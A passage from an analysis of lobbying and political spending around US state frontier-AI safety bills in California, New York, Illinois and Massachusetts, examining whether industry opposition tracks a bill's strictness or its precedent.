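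Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying spending on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). The AI Alliance, an industry-backed group, paid for advertisements against the RAISE Act, according to *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*.

### Developers paid more attention to the text

In Illinois, the trade groups concentrated on the audit requirement, the one major provision that California and New York lacked. NetChoice (2026) asked legislators to reject SB 315 or at least remove the audits, and suggested a study of whether qualified auditors existed. *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Jeremy Kudon, the American Innovators Network's director, complained that the audit broke with a plan for three states to follow the same framework. A year earlier,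 his network had been trying to stop New York from adopting a law at all. OpenAI also wanted the states' laws to match, but it accepted the audit.

The amendments to SB 315 satisfied legislators more than lobbyists. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, had said that nothing in the first text would stop his next-door neighbor from working as an auditor. Edly-Allen, the bill's sponsor, tightened the requirements for auditors, which eased some Republicans' concerns, and only five senators voted no. TechNet repeated its objection after seeing the new text.

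The two kinds of opponent are easier to tell apart in Massachusetts. In a July 1 letter, two trade associations, CCIA and SIIA (2026), opposed the state's proposed rules because of the yearly audit. They wanted Massachusetts to study whether a workable system of outside checks existed, as Virginia had decided to do. The Senate adopted the much stricter evaluations three weeks later, so the evaluations can't have caused the associations' opposition. The evaluations do seem to explain OpenAI's opposition, since the company asked for an Illinois-style audit instead.

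Anthropic's positions are harder to explain by how strict the bills were. After its cautious response to SB 1047, it supported SB 53, SB 315 and the Massachusetts text, each stricter than the one before. A developer's view of the risks can evidently change as much as the bills do.

### Where Leading the Future came from

The largest organized opponent is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, the AI company Perplexity and others launched it in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale is also a donor.

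Its co-founder Josh Vlasto told Axios that it backs candidates who want a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails" (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). By late June 2026, it had taken part in nearly 30 races. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* puts the group's spending at about $24 million, with a reported $50 million left.

SB 315's AI text and the Massachusetts evaluations did not exist when Leading the Future began, so they could not have prompted it. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 eleven months earlier. Shortly before the launch, New York passed the RAISE Act in June, the Senate rejected the federal moratorium on July 1, and Wiener expanded SB 53 a week later. The Senate vote may have mattered most, because the moratorium would have blocked state AI laws without anyone having to win a state election. That is a guess based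 on the timing, since the donors have other interests in Washington too.

Adam Kovacevich, who founded the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg he thinks Leading the Future was instead a response to Anthropic's growing involvement in AI legislation, and doubts it would have appeared otherwise. But Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only in September 2025, after Leading the Future launched. It had registered to lobby in New York only that July, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). If Kovacevich is right, the donors must have acted mostly on what they expected Anthropic to do.

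SB 1047 may still have helped organized opposition form. Pluribus News reported in 2024 that the fight over the bill had mobilized the venture capital industry, and that Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, was warning about the precedent it would set. But SB 1047 was both the first major bill of its kind and the strictest, so we can't tell from the investors' reaction which of those worried them more.

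Build American AI, the advocacy arm of the super PAC Leading the Future, expressed support for SB 315 in May 2026, after the Illinois House had passed the bill. The American Innovators Network opposed it, although Andreessen Horowitz backs both groups. Transformer reported that an OpenAI researcher saw the endorsement as a possible sign that the super PAC was improving. The endorsement came too late to help the bill, and OpenAI had already endorsed the same text, so Build American AI risked little by supporting it. Still, a group determined to prevent any state precedent would have had little reason to praise the strictest one so far.

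### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's best-known target was Bores, who ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. By March, it had spent $1.95 million on advertisements against him, compared with about $600,000 from a group supporting him, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* puts final spending at $8.15 million against him and $19.26 million for him, much of it from groups with ties to Anthropic.

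Leading the Future defeated Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, but the winner had co-sponsored the law. Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, beat Bores by 39.1% to 35.0% after promising to pursue the same AI agenda in Congress. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

The attacks may not have caused Bores's defeat, either. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash nearly got him elected. A March poll put Bores a point ahead of Lasher, but Public First Action, a group on Bores's side, released it. Lasher also had the backing of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and $10 million in support from a group funded by Michael Bloomberg. AI may not have decided many votes, since it ranked 29th of 39 issues in a national survey that Rogelberg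 cites.

Bores warned that the spending would deter other legislators, according to Newsday (2026), and Kovacevich agrees that such campaigns are partly meant as a signal to politicians. The result of one race can't show whether the signal worked, because any legislators it deterred would have quietly dropped a bill or never written one. Others may have drawn the opposite lesson, since Bores attracted more than twice as much money in support as in opposition.

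In Utah, Doug Fiefia won his race for the state Senate on the same day. The White House had pressed Fiefia, a Republican, to drop an AI transparency bill, and he responded by campaigning against AI super PACs. To measure deterrence properly, researchers would have to compare the bills legislators introduced before and after the attacks, both where the attacks occurred and where they didn't. They would also have to account for that summer's alarming AI incidents, which gave legislators a separate reason to act.

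### Supporters organize too

A strong bill can draw supporters. SB 1047 had 39 registered supporters in June 2024. That September, at least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting it, according to an encyclopedia article on the bill.

But SB 53, a mild bill, attracted at least as much support. It had 54 registered supporters, not counting two duplicate entries for Encode, and only about ten of them had supported SB 1047. The new ones included California's labor federation, Common Sense Media and several parents' groups. SB 1047's publicity may have helped recruit them, so the comparison doesn't prove that a modest first bill would have attracted the same support.

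Supporters of AI safety rules seem to have spent campaign money more in response to their opponents' spending than to the text of any bill. WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* reports that the attacks on Bores prompted groups linked to Anthropic to enter the race. By late June 2026, groups favoring AI safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the year's elections, compared with $22 million from groups favoring lighter regulation. That lead could be temporary, because Meta has set aside $65 million to elect AI-friendly state officials, according to a New York Times report cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

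This sequence fits Schattschneider's idea that losers try to widen a fight. Industry groups lost in Albany and Washington in the summer of 2025, then took the dispute to voters. According to Axios, their money made AI a more visible issue, which helped candidates like Fiefia who wanted to talk about it.

In Massachusetts, supporters organized before the bill reached its strictest form. MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026) reported broad approval of state safety rules in a survey of 1,264 registered voters that ended on July 1. The results deserve some caution because Anthropic, an interested company, paid for the survey. *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026) reports that the company's staff gave to candidates and political committees there while legislators were considering the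 rules.

### Strictness or precedent?

If strictness provokes opposition, concessions should reduce it. After concessions in California, twelve groups dropped their opposition and four others softened their positions. Strictness would also explain why OpenAI backed the Illinois bill but not the one in Massachusetts. If opponents fear any precedent, however, they should fight mild bills too, and some have. The trade groups opposed SB 53, the American Innovators Network opposed a training data bill in New York, and the White House opposed Fiefia's bill in Utah.

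Opponents may instead react to whatever a bill adds to existing law, an explanation that fits most of these cases. In 2024 and 2025, almost every duty in a frontier AI bill was new, so even a mild bill met resistance. By 2026, the opponents of SB 315 had mostly stopped fighting safety frameworks and were fighting audits. If so, a sponsor should worry less about how strict the bill is overall and more about how far it goes beyond the laws that companies already obey.

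A state could test this by introducing an exact copy of Illinois's SB 315. If trade groups ignored it, strictness alone could not be the trigger. If they fought it as hard as before, they would seem to object to audits wherever a state requires them. Dated lobbying contracts would also help, because a company that hires lobbyists before anyone has seen a draft can't be reacting to its clauses. A jump in spending the week after a sponsor adds liability would suggest that the text provoked it. California's quarterly totals are too coarse to show that timing.

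For sponsors, the origin of the opposition may now matter less than its size. In the earlier invented example, opponents who had already organized fought both drafts, so the sponsor gained nothing by choosing the weaker one. Future sponsors are closer to that position now that Leading the Future has $50 million. But even $50 million can't pay for a campaign against every legislator who backs an AI bill, so a strict bill might still affect whom the group attacks, even if the group would have existed anyway. A sponsor's prominence might also affect this. Bores, who led the fight for the RAISE Act, drew $8 million in attacks, while the AI groups largely ignored Lasher, who had put his name to the same bill.
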